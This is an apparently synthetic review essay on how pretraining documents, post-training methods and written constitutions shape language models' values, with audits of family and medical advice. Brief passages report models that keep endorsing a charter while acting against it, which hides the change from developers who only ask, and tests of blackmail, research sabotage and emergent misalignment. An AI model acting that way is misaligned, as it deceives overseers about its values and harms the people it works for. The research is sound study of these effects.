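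Tice and colleagues' results partly answer this, since a large difference remained after post-training. But they used no reinforcement learning, and the critics expect that stage to matter most as companies devote more of their computation to it. The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Anthropic's better-aligned models remained better aligned than the others, but the company chose training tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the training didn't work against their alignment. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers found similar effects tended to disappear when models were trained to reason.

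Baines and colleagues tested whether pretraining documents affect what a model learns from later examples that fit two different principles. They invented a trading world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to voyages, and continued the pretraining of models with up to 110 billion parameters on documents about it. In one version of the documents, dispatchers followed a charter that shares work out fairly. In the other, dispatchers chose the cheapest crew. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the principles led to different choices. The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time when it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time when it had been trained on the documents about profit.

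When the researchers changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour profit over the charter, the first figure fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer who checked the model only by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

The documents also only partly taught the models rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model obeyed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The trading world was artificial and most results come from a single training run, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that a stance learned from documents will last if even a little later training contradicts it.

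### An AI's obedience and a person's

The aligned answer in Tice and colleagues' questions usually leaves an important decision to developers or other overseers. A model that chooses this answer gives little weight to its own autonomy, but it could still give great weight to the user's autonomy and advise every adult to ignore their parents' objections to a marriage. Accepting correction from a developer and deferring to a father both show respect for authority, but training text can portray one as sensible and the other as weak.

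Few experiments have looked for a connection between the two. Tice and colleagues gave their models a personality questionnaire and found that the synthetic documents barely changed traits such as agreeableness and openness. Before post-training, the documents about good AI lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences. This suggests that training on documents about how AI should behave has a fairly narrow effect, though the questionnaire didn't cover family duties or obedience.

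Post-training provides better evidence of a link. Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Although the dilemma was always the user's, the training also improved the model's own conduct when it had a chance to blackmail someone or sabotage research. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. Advice to people and the model's own behaviour therefore seem to draw on some of the same learned reasoning, at least about rules and oversight. Anthropic didn't report whether training a model to accept oversight changes its advice to someone with a demanding parent.

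Harmful training can also affect a model's social views. In another test, Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. All the models became broadly misaligned, including the one pretrained on documents about good AI. After training on the medical advice, one of the filtered model's answers was that society should strictly enforce gender roles and that men should hold most decision-making power. The researchers chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such views were.

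*Alignment Pretraining* also can't be used to estimate how strongly documents about families would affect advice about families. Text about an AI facing a high-stakes choice is rare, so adding synthetic documents that make up 1% of a corpus can greatly increase the amount of it. The same share of documents about parents, marriage and duty would make much less difference, because nearly every kind of text in a corpus already discusses them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) comes closer to ordinary moral questions. It trains models on synthetic reports and policy documents about compassion for animals, and compares them with models trained on questions and answers with similar content.

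## What training after pretraining selects, adds and amplifies

A finished assistant's defaults may come from its pretraining corpus. They may also come from post-training, through the people who wrote and rated its training examples, written principles, or the methods that turn ratings into rewards. Evidence supports both sources. The base version of OLMo 3 already matched the political direction of its corpus, and articles from Chinese state media changed Llama 2's answers about China. But the effects of documents about AI shrank after post-training. The most direct way to separate the two sources is to compare a base model with the assistant its developer made from it, because both went through the same pretraining.

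### The same questions before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, make the boldest claim for post-training. They tested seven pairs of small open models, each a base model and its chat version, from three Western and four Chinese companies. The models judged invented incidents. In one, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and gets shot down, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was deliberate. The model chose which country had acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers tried all 28 pairings of eight countries and swapped the roles. They kept the 31 scenarios, out of 79, in which models usually reversed their choice when the question was reversed. The score for China was:

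favourability = log P(China) − log P(other country)

A score of zero means no preference. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The chat version scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Post-training moved all three Western models away from China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training.

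The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. If each company's direction were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. When the chat models had to explain their reasons before choosing, even Qwen picked China's side only about half the time, although its probabilities still favoured China.

A base model may also have a leaning that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. Mistral's base model gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of its views. The other base models chose letters, but they may have treated the question as an exam exercise. Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't tell whether post-training installs a bias or makes an existing one measurable. Their result is therefore compatible with the state media experiment, which measured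 how favourably a model writes about leaders and institutions.

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, found similar timing for a different default, which countries models choose to write about. They asked eight models 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, in 24 languages and told the models to choose the place themselves. The models mostly chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. Among other countries, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States most often, and one chose the two equally often. The first clear signs of these regional preferences appeared after supervised fine-tuning, not during pretraining.

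This study measured which countries a model mentions rather than its values. But the result suggests that post-training can produce a default by accident, since developers have no obvious reason to promote Japan.

### Moral distinctions inside base models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined models' hidden states instead of their answers. It compared seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to their instruction-tuned (assistant) versions.

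The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenes for each moral foundation, and about 200 in which somebody only breaks a social convention. They recorded the model's hidden state, its internal numbers, at the end of each scene. To get a concept vector for authority, they subtracted the average hidden state for the contrasting scenes from the average for the authority scenes. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's hidden state lay along the vector. If posts about authority score higher than the comparison posts, the model separates authority from other concepts in text that wasn't used to build the vector.

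separability = W / σ

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores of one group of posts would have to move to match those of the other group. Dividing it by σ, the standard deviation of the scores, makes models with different internal scales comparable. Suppose the authority posts score 2 points higher than the comparison posts, the two sets of scores have the same shape, and σ is 5. The separability is then 2/5, or 0.4.

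All seven base models separated all five moral foundations, with separability values from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median, at 0.39, and loyalty the lowest, at 0.24. Post-training affected model families differently. It raised the separability of care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and that of purity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, but lowered it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It had little effect on the largest Llama model. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires a moral structure acquired in pretraining rather than creating one.

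The first half of this conclusion is less certain than the second. The researchers measured each change at the layer where the base model separated the foundation best, so their method records a loss when an assistant separates it just as well but at a different layer. In some cases the separation was also weak, with a random post about the foundation outscoring a random comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

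What counts as a base model is also somewhat uncertain. Bladon and Bent excluded the base version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, because it behaved so differently from the other six. They suspect that its training included examples of instructions and answers. If other developers do the same, some of the structure in "base" models may come from text written to train assistants.

### Telling values apart and taking sides

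Separability measures whether a model can detect that a text is about authority, not whether the model favours authority. A model has to detect that shared topic to predict both a sermon about obeying one's parents and a blog post that mocks the sermon. Two models could both score 0.4 and give opposite advice to a woman whose father dislikes her fiancé. So the high score for authority in base models is no evidence that they favour obedience.

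Yu and colleagues also tested whether the models use these distinctions. They steered each model by adding a concept vector to its hidden states while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, adding the vector steadily raised the model's score for that foundation, and subtracting it lowered the score. Post-training changed the size of this effect. Steering of the same relative strength had more than three times as much effect on the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B as on its base version, while the Qwen assistants responded less than their base models.

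Steering shows that adding the vector can change an answer, but not which consideration determines the answer without it. Pretraining could supply the concepts of duty and choice, and post-training could then determine which one the model's advice favors. In that case, the default would result from both the corpus and the post-training data.

### When stances move during post-training

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked when models' stances changed during post-training. They post-trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and saved copies at regular intervals. Each copy answered 550 questions, such as whether a country should stop immigration, across 11 topics. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers recorded how much these probabilities changed and what fraction of training had passed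 when they neared their highest or lowest point.

They fine-tuned the models on either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. After training on Alpaca, its probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but its probability of a supportive one rose by 0.15. This matches the datasets' own examples on the test topics, of which 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

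This comparison avoids the main objection to Bladon and Bent's test. If fine-tuning only exposed views the model already had by teaching it to answer questions, both datasets should have produced similar stances. They didn't, so the content of the examples must have mattered. Neither dataset was made to teach political opinions. WildChat's neutral answers probably reflect OpenAI's post-training of GPT-3.5, so a developer who trains on such conversations can copy another company's choices without deciding to.

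Preference optimisation changed the stances less. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed when the researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of answer pairs. PPO trains a separate model to predict people's ratings, then rewards answers with high predicted ratings and penalises large departures from the starting model. DPO learns directly from the pairs, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO.

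| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. Most of the table fits that description, but a rise of 0.27 on climate change is larger than the rise in support for immigration that Alpaca caused.

### Why many preference pairs teach little about values

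The DPO formula helps to explain the small changes:

loss = −log s(β × [log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))])

Here w is the preferred answer and l is the rejected one. The probability that the model now gives an answer is p, and p₀ is the same probability before DPO began. The function s maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the starting model constrains the result. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

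Suppose a man asks a model whether to leave his job to care for his mother. The model writes two answers, both telling him to keep the job, and an annotator prefers the clearer one. Training makes that answer more likely and the other less likely. Because both give the same advice, the model's tendency to give that advice changes little. If the rejected answer had told him to leave, the same preference for clarity would also have taught the model to favor keeping a job over caring for a parent.

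Bhatia and colleagues found that most pairs of answers in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, another popular dataset, differed in tone, length or style but hardly at all in stance. They then made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. On immigration, DPO now raised the smaller Llama model's probability of support by 0.53 when support was the preferred side. When opposition was preferred, the model moved only part of the way, because fine-tuning had left it with a low probability of opposing. SimPO raised support by 0.15, and PPO barely changed it, probably because PPO penalizes departures from the starting model.

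So an annotator's values can affect a model only if they give the annotator a reason to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. The values of whoever wrote the answers limit that choice. If every candidate answer about the mother favours the job, an annotator who believes in family duty can't express that belief by choosing between them.

The study began with finished base models and left pretraining's share of the influence to future work. It shows that fine-tuning can quickly replace a base model's stance on a public issue, but not how much of that stance would have survived a company's full post-training.

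### How training amplifies a majority

Post-training data usually contains more of some people's opinions than of others'. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce or exaggerate such an imbalance. They used American survey questions that the majorities of two groups answered differently. The groups differed by party, education or religion, and the party comparison used 200 questions. For each comparison, the researchers built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

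They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths, all starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Before the last stage of each path, the models trained on balanced data, so most had no strong preference yet.

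For two groups, 1 and 2, the agreement score is:

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the majority answer of group 1, and n₂ is the same for group 2. If p is group 1's share of the training examples, the amplification score is:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the training examples give Democrats' answers and, after training on them, the model gives the Democratic answer to 84 of 100 questions and the Republican answer to the other 16. Its agreement with Democrats is 84 / (84 + 16) = 0.84, and the amplification is 0.84 − 0.70 = 0.14.

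All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions that the training data covered in different words. Always picking the most likely answer, which can turn a 70% majority into 100% as in the earlier example about a woman's job, explains at most part of this, because the amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities of the answers. It also remained when they mixed in ordinary tasks or started from models that had already been through post-training.

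Having the model write out its reasoning before answering brought its agreement close to the proportions in the data. On questions the training data didn't cover, the models' preferences still moved towards the majority, but less, and levelled off once one group had more than about 70% of the examples.

Amplification could also reconcile two earlier findings from the audit by Ceron and colleagues. OLMo 3's fine-tuning data leaned further left than its pretraining corpus, yet post-training hardly changed how closely the model's stances correlated with that corpus. The correlation would stay the same even if every stance became twice as strong. Pretraining could therefore set the political direction while post-training strengthens it, although Ceron and colleagues didn't test this.

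### Which methods can undo a preference

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove preferences that training had produced. They fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, which gave agreement scores from 0.00 to 0.99. They trained each copy further along the five paths and varied the mixture only in the last stage.

| Path | Amplification in the first experiment | Removing an existing preference |
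|---|---|---|
| SFT | Strong | A second round of SFT works with a roughly balanced mixture |
| SFT, then DPO | Strong | Extreme preferences need a clear majority of opposing answers |
| SFT, then GRPO | Weak | Similar to DPO, but fails for some extreme preferences |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | Strong | Less effective than either two-stage path |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | Weakest | Keeps the most of the original preference |

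A second round of fine-tuning brought every copy to equal agreement when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started. Strong preferences are hard to change with GRPO. If a model gives the same answer every time it tries a question, all its attempts earn the same reward, so training has no better attempt to reinforce.

The results for the three-stage paths need some caution because those models trained on the original mixture in two stages before the researchers tried to correct them, while the two-stage models trained on it in only one. Their preferences may have lasted longer because of the extra training as well as the combination of methods.

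A corrected model can also be less stable than one that never needed correction. In the two-stage tests, some models first learned a Republican preference and then a Democratic one. When the researchers partly reversed the weight changes from the last stage, these models switched sides on 59% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that had leaned the same way throughout almost never switched. Someone who measured only the finished models' opinions could not have told the two kinds apart.

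### How preferences pass to other models

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher", a method called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a teacher's opinions pass to the student when the training questions contain no opinions. They chose pairs of Llama teachers that leaned towards opposite groups, and had them answer 5,000 questions from one of three standard tests: pronoun puzzles, exam questions or arithmetic word problems. Students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families then learned from those answers. The researchers compared the students afterwards:

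preference gap = agreement of student 1 − agreement of student 2

Student 1 learned from the teacher that favoured group 1, and student 2 from the teacher that favoured group 2. The gap was positive for every combination of test, student, group comparison and training path. It also appeared on opinion questions that the teachers' training had not covered. The teachers had unusually strong preferences, so a typical commercial model would probably pass on less. But the result means a developer can't make a student's training data neutral just by removing opinions from it.

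Liu and colleagues found that the same mixture of opinions can produce different defaults with different training methods, so a developer can't predict a model's defaults from the data alone. They trained on survey answers and treated each group as if all its members held the majority view. They didn't ask the models for advice about parents or employers.

### Does a written constitution repeat the corpus's values?

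Some developers write down the values they want a model to have. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and learns from the results. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) argues that this can codify the biases of the corpus instead of correcting them, because the people who wrote the principles belong to the culture that also supplied most of the text.

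Pourdavood gave Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagreed strongly about them and because they fitted one of six areas related to the constitution. Claude's answers were most similar to those of Germany (correlation 0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For example, it always rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02.

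He attributes the extreme answers to the wording of the principles. A model following the principle "Choose the response that is least discriminatory" has to go as far as possible in one direction, which on a survey question means choosing the end of the scale.

This is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates how unusual Claude is. A national average rarely reaches the end of a scale because it combines people who answer 10 with people who answer 1, but many individuals choose an endpoint. A Dutch woman who answered 10 would also fall outside the range of national averages, so falling outside that range doesn't show that no human holds the same view.

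The study also can't isolate the constitution's effect, because Pourdavood tested only finished models, with no base model and no version trained without the principles. Removing the instruction to complete a survey led to many more refusals, but Claude's remaining answers hardly changed. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar answers. This suggests that the values come from training, not the prompt. But both models come from the same company, and Pourdavood accepts that pretraining and human ratings may have contributed. The GPT model that Atari and colleagues tested was also Western-leaning and an outlier, though OpenAI had not used Anthropic's constitution, so a constitution is not necessary for either pattern.

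Anthropic had considered the problem that Pourdavood describes by the time it published its principles in 2023. It said it had drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because people with different legal and cultural backgrounds wrote it and every UN member state had accepted at least part of it. Anthropic had also added principles to make the model consider how people outside the West would view an answer.

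Those reasons don't determine how a model should weigh one right or duty against another. The Declaration calls the family the fundamental unit of society and says everyone has duties to the community. The principles Pourdavood connects with his questions mostly concern equality, freedom and discrimination. A different selection from the same document might have produced a model that gives family duties more weight. Asking the public doesn't remove the problem, because someone has to decide whom to ask. In one experiment, about 1,000 people helped write a constitution and the resulting model showed less bias on several measures, but all the participants were American.

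A better test would train copies of one base model on different principles. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, did something close to this with values from Anthropic's newer constitution. They trained copies of four open base models on one value at a time, and measured how often each copy acted on other values when two of them conflicted. If a is the original rate for a value and b is the rate after training on a different one, the effect is:

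effect = (b − a) / (1 − a), if the rate rises

effect = (b − a) / a, if it falls

Suppose a model acts on honesty in 40% of conflicts, and training it on kindness raises this to 70%. The effect is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.5, so the training removed half of the cases in which the model had not acted on honesty. If the rate fell to 20% instead, the effect would be (0.2 − 0.4) / 0.4 = −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's hidden states when it applied the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.45. Reading a constitution therefore gives little idea of which unstated values a model will also pick up. A principle about equality could change how a model treats a father's authority, even if the people who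 wrote the principle never considered fathers.

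## Autonomy: whose choice the model's advice defends

Advice about a family conflict usually has to favour either the person who asks or the relatives who want something else. Jeripity Venkata's audit is the most direct test of which side current models take. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas. In one, a student hates the degree their parents took out loans to pay for. In another, a family is already planning the writer's marriage to someone the writer feels nothing for.

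### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Each dilemma had four versions: one in English, one in the local language, and the same two with a sentence such as "I am from India" added. The plain English version served only as the American baseline and produced 30 answers, one from each of three models on each of ten dilemmas. The remaining three versions were used for each of the other nine countries and produced 810 answers, for a total of 840. The paper reports seven languages but lists nine.

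Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata averaged the two scores. The comparison figure, or anchor, is the country's average answer to one World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (country's average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

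gap = advice score − anchor

A positive gap means the advice is more individualist than the survey answers would predict. The paper's example is a married woman in India whose husband expects her to give up her job. If a model's advice scores 3.9 and the anchor is 2.08, the gap is +1.82. But 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions in the audit. The paper's list of anchors gives 1.00 for the question that goes with this dilemma, which would make the gap +2.90.

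The gap averaged +0.76 over all 840 answers, with averages of +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Jeripity Venkata reports that the gap was largest for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82). It was negative only for Japan (−0.43). The table splits the gap into its two parts for eight of the countries, using averages calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Country | Average advice score | Average anchor | Gap |
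|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

By these figures, Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. The advice for Indian users was the least individualist, almost exactly in the middle of the scale. It stayed there when the prompt was in English and only named India, so the models adapted to the country.

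Separating the two parts also changes how the Japanese result looks. Japanese users got about the same advice as Mexican and Chinese users, and Japan's gap is negative because its anchor is so high. Jeripity Venkata attributes the result to old stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan, which models could have picked up from outsiders' writing, but that explanation depends on whether the anchor is right.

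### What the survey anchors measure

Four of the questions used as anchors have the wrong label. The "divorce" question is about respect for authority. Question 71, labelled "authority", is the anchor for the dilemmas about a manager, a doctor and the unwanted degree, but it measures confidence in the government in the data file that IHSN catalogues. Question 75, labelled "gender" and used for the dilemma about the woman's career, appears in IHSN's German file as confidence in universities. Question 31, labelled "obedience", is the statement that men make better business executives than women do, according to IHSN. It is the anchor for the dilemmas about an eldest child who wants to move abroad and someone who could report a relative's wrongdoing.

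The paper's anchors suggest that it used the wrong questions, rather than the right questions with misprinted numbers. On "authority", China scores 1.00, the most deferential end of the scale, while Mexico scores 5.00 and Brazil 4.93. This order makes more sense for trust in government than for deference to managers and doctors.

The rescaling is also doubtful. Japan's anchor is exactly 5.00 in four of the ten dilemmas, but a national average can equal the highest possible answer only if everyone in the sample gave that answer. The calculation probably used the highest and lowest national averages instead of the ends of the answer scale. If so, an anchor shows only where a country stands relative to others, and subtracting it from a judge's score makes little sense. Whatever the cause, Japan's gap in those four dilemmas could not be positive, because the judges' scale also stops at 5.

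The judges' scores for the models' advice are uncertain too. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, which is modest for two readings of the same answer. The judges also knew the user's country, so they may have scored identical advice differently for a German and a Japanese user. Jeripity Venkata worked alone and had no human raters from the ten countries to check the scores. The +0.76 is therefore poor evidence of how far the models are from local values, although some of the audit's other results don't depend on the anchors.

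### Marriage and work

The gaps varied widely by topic and were largest for the woman's career (+1.85), the arranged marriage (about +1.8) and an unhappy marriage (+1.44). Only the dilemma about challenging a manager had a clearly negative gap (−0.26), meaning the models were more deferential than the anchor predicts.

With the anchors added back, the advice itself scored an average of about 4.3 for the woman's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for the manager, so the contrast between marriage and work doesn't depend on the survey comparison. The models also didn't defer to every professional authority. The dilemma about questioning a doctor had a positive gap, even though it uses the same anchor as the one about the manager.

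The wording may partly explain this. The user says that objecting openly at this workplace can seriously damage a career, so advice to be careful also protects the user's own interests, and an individualist friend might give the same advice.

DeepSeek-V3 also scored how strongly each answer promoted personal autonomy. Claude and GPT-5.4 averaged about 4.6 and Gemini 4.4, and scores were high in all ten dilemmas, including the one about the manager. A model can recommend caution and still leave the decision to the user. Family orientation averaged 2.77 and deference to authority 3.15. Interpreting these scores doesn't require a survey anchor, but they come from a single judge, because Llama's scores on these measures hardly varied.

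The dilemmas also favour autonomy. In most of them the person asking is under pressure from others, although Jeripity Venkata describes the dilemmas as symmetric, and several state a clear wish, such as "I do not want to give up my career." A model trained to help whoever is asking would look individualist on such questions even if it had no general preference for individual choice. The audit could have separated these explanations by adding a version in which the husband asks how to get his wife to stay at home. A model that defended her right to work would be defending autonomy, while one that helped him persuade her would be siding with the user.

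### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied what Claude said to real users. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, about nine in ten of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended mainly on interpretation rather than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values that guided each answer. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't suit them and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the labels they checked.

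The most common values were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). No form of autonomy was in the top ten, and the tenth most common value appeared in 5.3% of conversations, so no single autonomy value can have appeared more often than that. Jeripity Venkata, however, cites the study as finding that Claude emphasises personal autonomy and enablement in about 35% of exchanges. The study used 3,307 labels, and several related ones could add up to more than 5.3%.

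Autonomy was easier to find in particular kinds of conversation. In relationship advice, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately often, which Huang and colleagues measured with this score:

score = (observed − expected) / √(expected × (1 − a) × (1 − b))

Here a is the value's share of all mentions of values, and b is the share that comes from one type of task. Suppose there are 10,000 mentions, of which 1% are "healthy boundaries" and 5% come from relationship advice. Chance would produce about 5 mentions of boundaries in relationship advice. If there are 40, the score is (40 − 5) / √(5 × 0.99 × 0.95), or about 16, which is very high. Yet boundaries would account for only 40 of the 500 mentions of values in relationship advice. A high score therefore doesn't mean that Claude usually tells people to set boundaries. A human counsellor might also mention them just as often.

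Claude usually supported the values that users expressed and strongly resisted them in only 3.0% of conversations. When people asked about relationships, it tended to acknowledge their concern and suggest another way to look at it. "Filial piety" (a child's duty to respect and care for parents) was among the rare values listed. It may have been rare because of Claude's preferences or because users seldom raised the subject.

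### Fifty medical dilemmas

In medicine, researchers can give the same dilemmas to models and to professionals. Medical ethics has a standard set of competing principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone who needs care). Chandak, Alkin and colleagues used these principles to build VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 cases with two medically reasonable options each, in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026). In one case, the choice is between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which protects them but overrides their wishes, and discharging them.

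Twenty-five American physicians chose an option in every case. Twelve models, in the role of an experienced physician advising a patient, answered each case ten times. The researchers then inferred how much weight each of them gave to the four principles. An option scores +1 on a principle it promotes, −1 on one it violates and 0 otherwise. If d is the first option's score minus the second's, and p is how often someone chooses the first option, then:

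log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A × d_A + w_B × d_B + w_N × d_N + w_J × d_J

The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice, and each w is a weight to be estimated. Suppose the first option is to accept a patient's refusal of surgery, which promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and the second is to operate anyway, which does the reverse. Then d_A is 2 and d_B is −2. Someone with a weight of 0.5 on autonomy and 0.2 on beneficence gets 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and would accept the refusal about 65% of the time. The researchers started with the choices in all 50 cases and found the weights that best fitted them.

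They then turned the four weights into shares that add up to one:

share of autonomy = exp(w_A / 0.262) / sum of exp(w / 0.262) over the four principles

If autonomy has a weight of 0.5 and the other values have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, autonomy's share is 54%. The conversion exaggerates differences between weights, so this doesn't mean that the patient's wishes won in 54% of cases.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7%. Eight of the twelve models were no further from the group's overall profile than most individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%. These low shares are evidence against a general bias towards individual choice in language models. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, partly funded the study.

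The physicians' range may be too generous a standard because each physician answered each case once, while each model answered ten times. Chance therefore affects the physicians' individual profiles more and makes them look more varied. The exact shares also depend on who scores the options. When other physicians rescored the options, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The comparison with the physicians who answered the cases was more stable, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from them.

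The models were also very consistent. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases. The physicians disagreed with one another much more, with a median level of disagreement equal to an 18–7 split. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Without the instruction to pick an option, about 99% of answers still recommended one.

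These figures compare repeated answers from one model with single answers from different people. An individual physician might be equally consistent if asked the same question ten times. But a patient who disagrees with a doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, who may well have different ones, whereas the same model will usually repeat its recommendation.

### Mentioning autonomy and acting on it

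The models in Chandak and colleagues' study usually discussed both sides before choosing. On average, their explanations covered 86% of the principles that mattered in a case, counting both options equally. But the models did not always act on the patient's wishes after discussing them. When the researchers reversed the sentences that expressed values, three leading models changed their decision 23% of the time, compared with less than 9% when the wording changed but the values stayed the same.

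Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, found a similar difference in a pilot with four models and two patient cases. The models acknowledged the patient's stated values every time but only modestly changed how aggressive a treatment they recommended. Statements about risk moved the recommendation by 31% of the possible range on average, and statements about autonomy by 9%. The low figure for autonomy is weak evidence that the models ignored patients, because a patient who wants to make their own decisions hasn't asked for more or less aggressive treatment.

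The same distinction matters for *PRINCIPLISMQA* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on 3,648 questions about medical ethics. It reports that models do best on autonomy and justice and struggle with beneficence, "often prioritizing patient autonomy or fairness over optimal medical outcomes." The scores don't support the claim about prioritizing. GPT-4.1 answered 79.5% of the multiple-choice questions about autonomy correctly and only 51.2% of those about beneficence, but on open questions about real dilemmas it scored almost the same on both (71.4% and 71.8%). Claude Sonnet 4 had the same pattern. Answers to the open questions also earn points for raising considerations that experts had raised, so a model can earn full marks for discussing autonomy even if it then recommends restraining the patient.

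### Patients, medical teams and committees

A model's support for autonomy may also depend on who is supposed to make the decision. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases and asked for a single-letter answer. Every model chose justice more often than any other principle, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was an option. When autonomy competed directly with beneficence, the models consistently favoured autonomy.

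The researchers then sorted the cases by whether a committee, a medical team or an individual had the final say. Compared with committee cases, the odds that the GPT models chose the option that respected autonomy were 5.71 times as high when an individual decided and 3.72 times as high when a medical team did. For example, if a model chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases, 5.71 times the odds would mean choosing it in about 71% of cases decided by an individual. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, because the models' choices seem to reflect the values expected of whoever is in charge.

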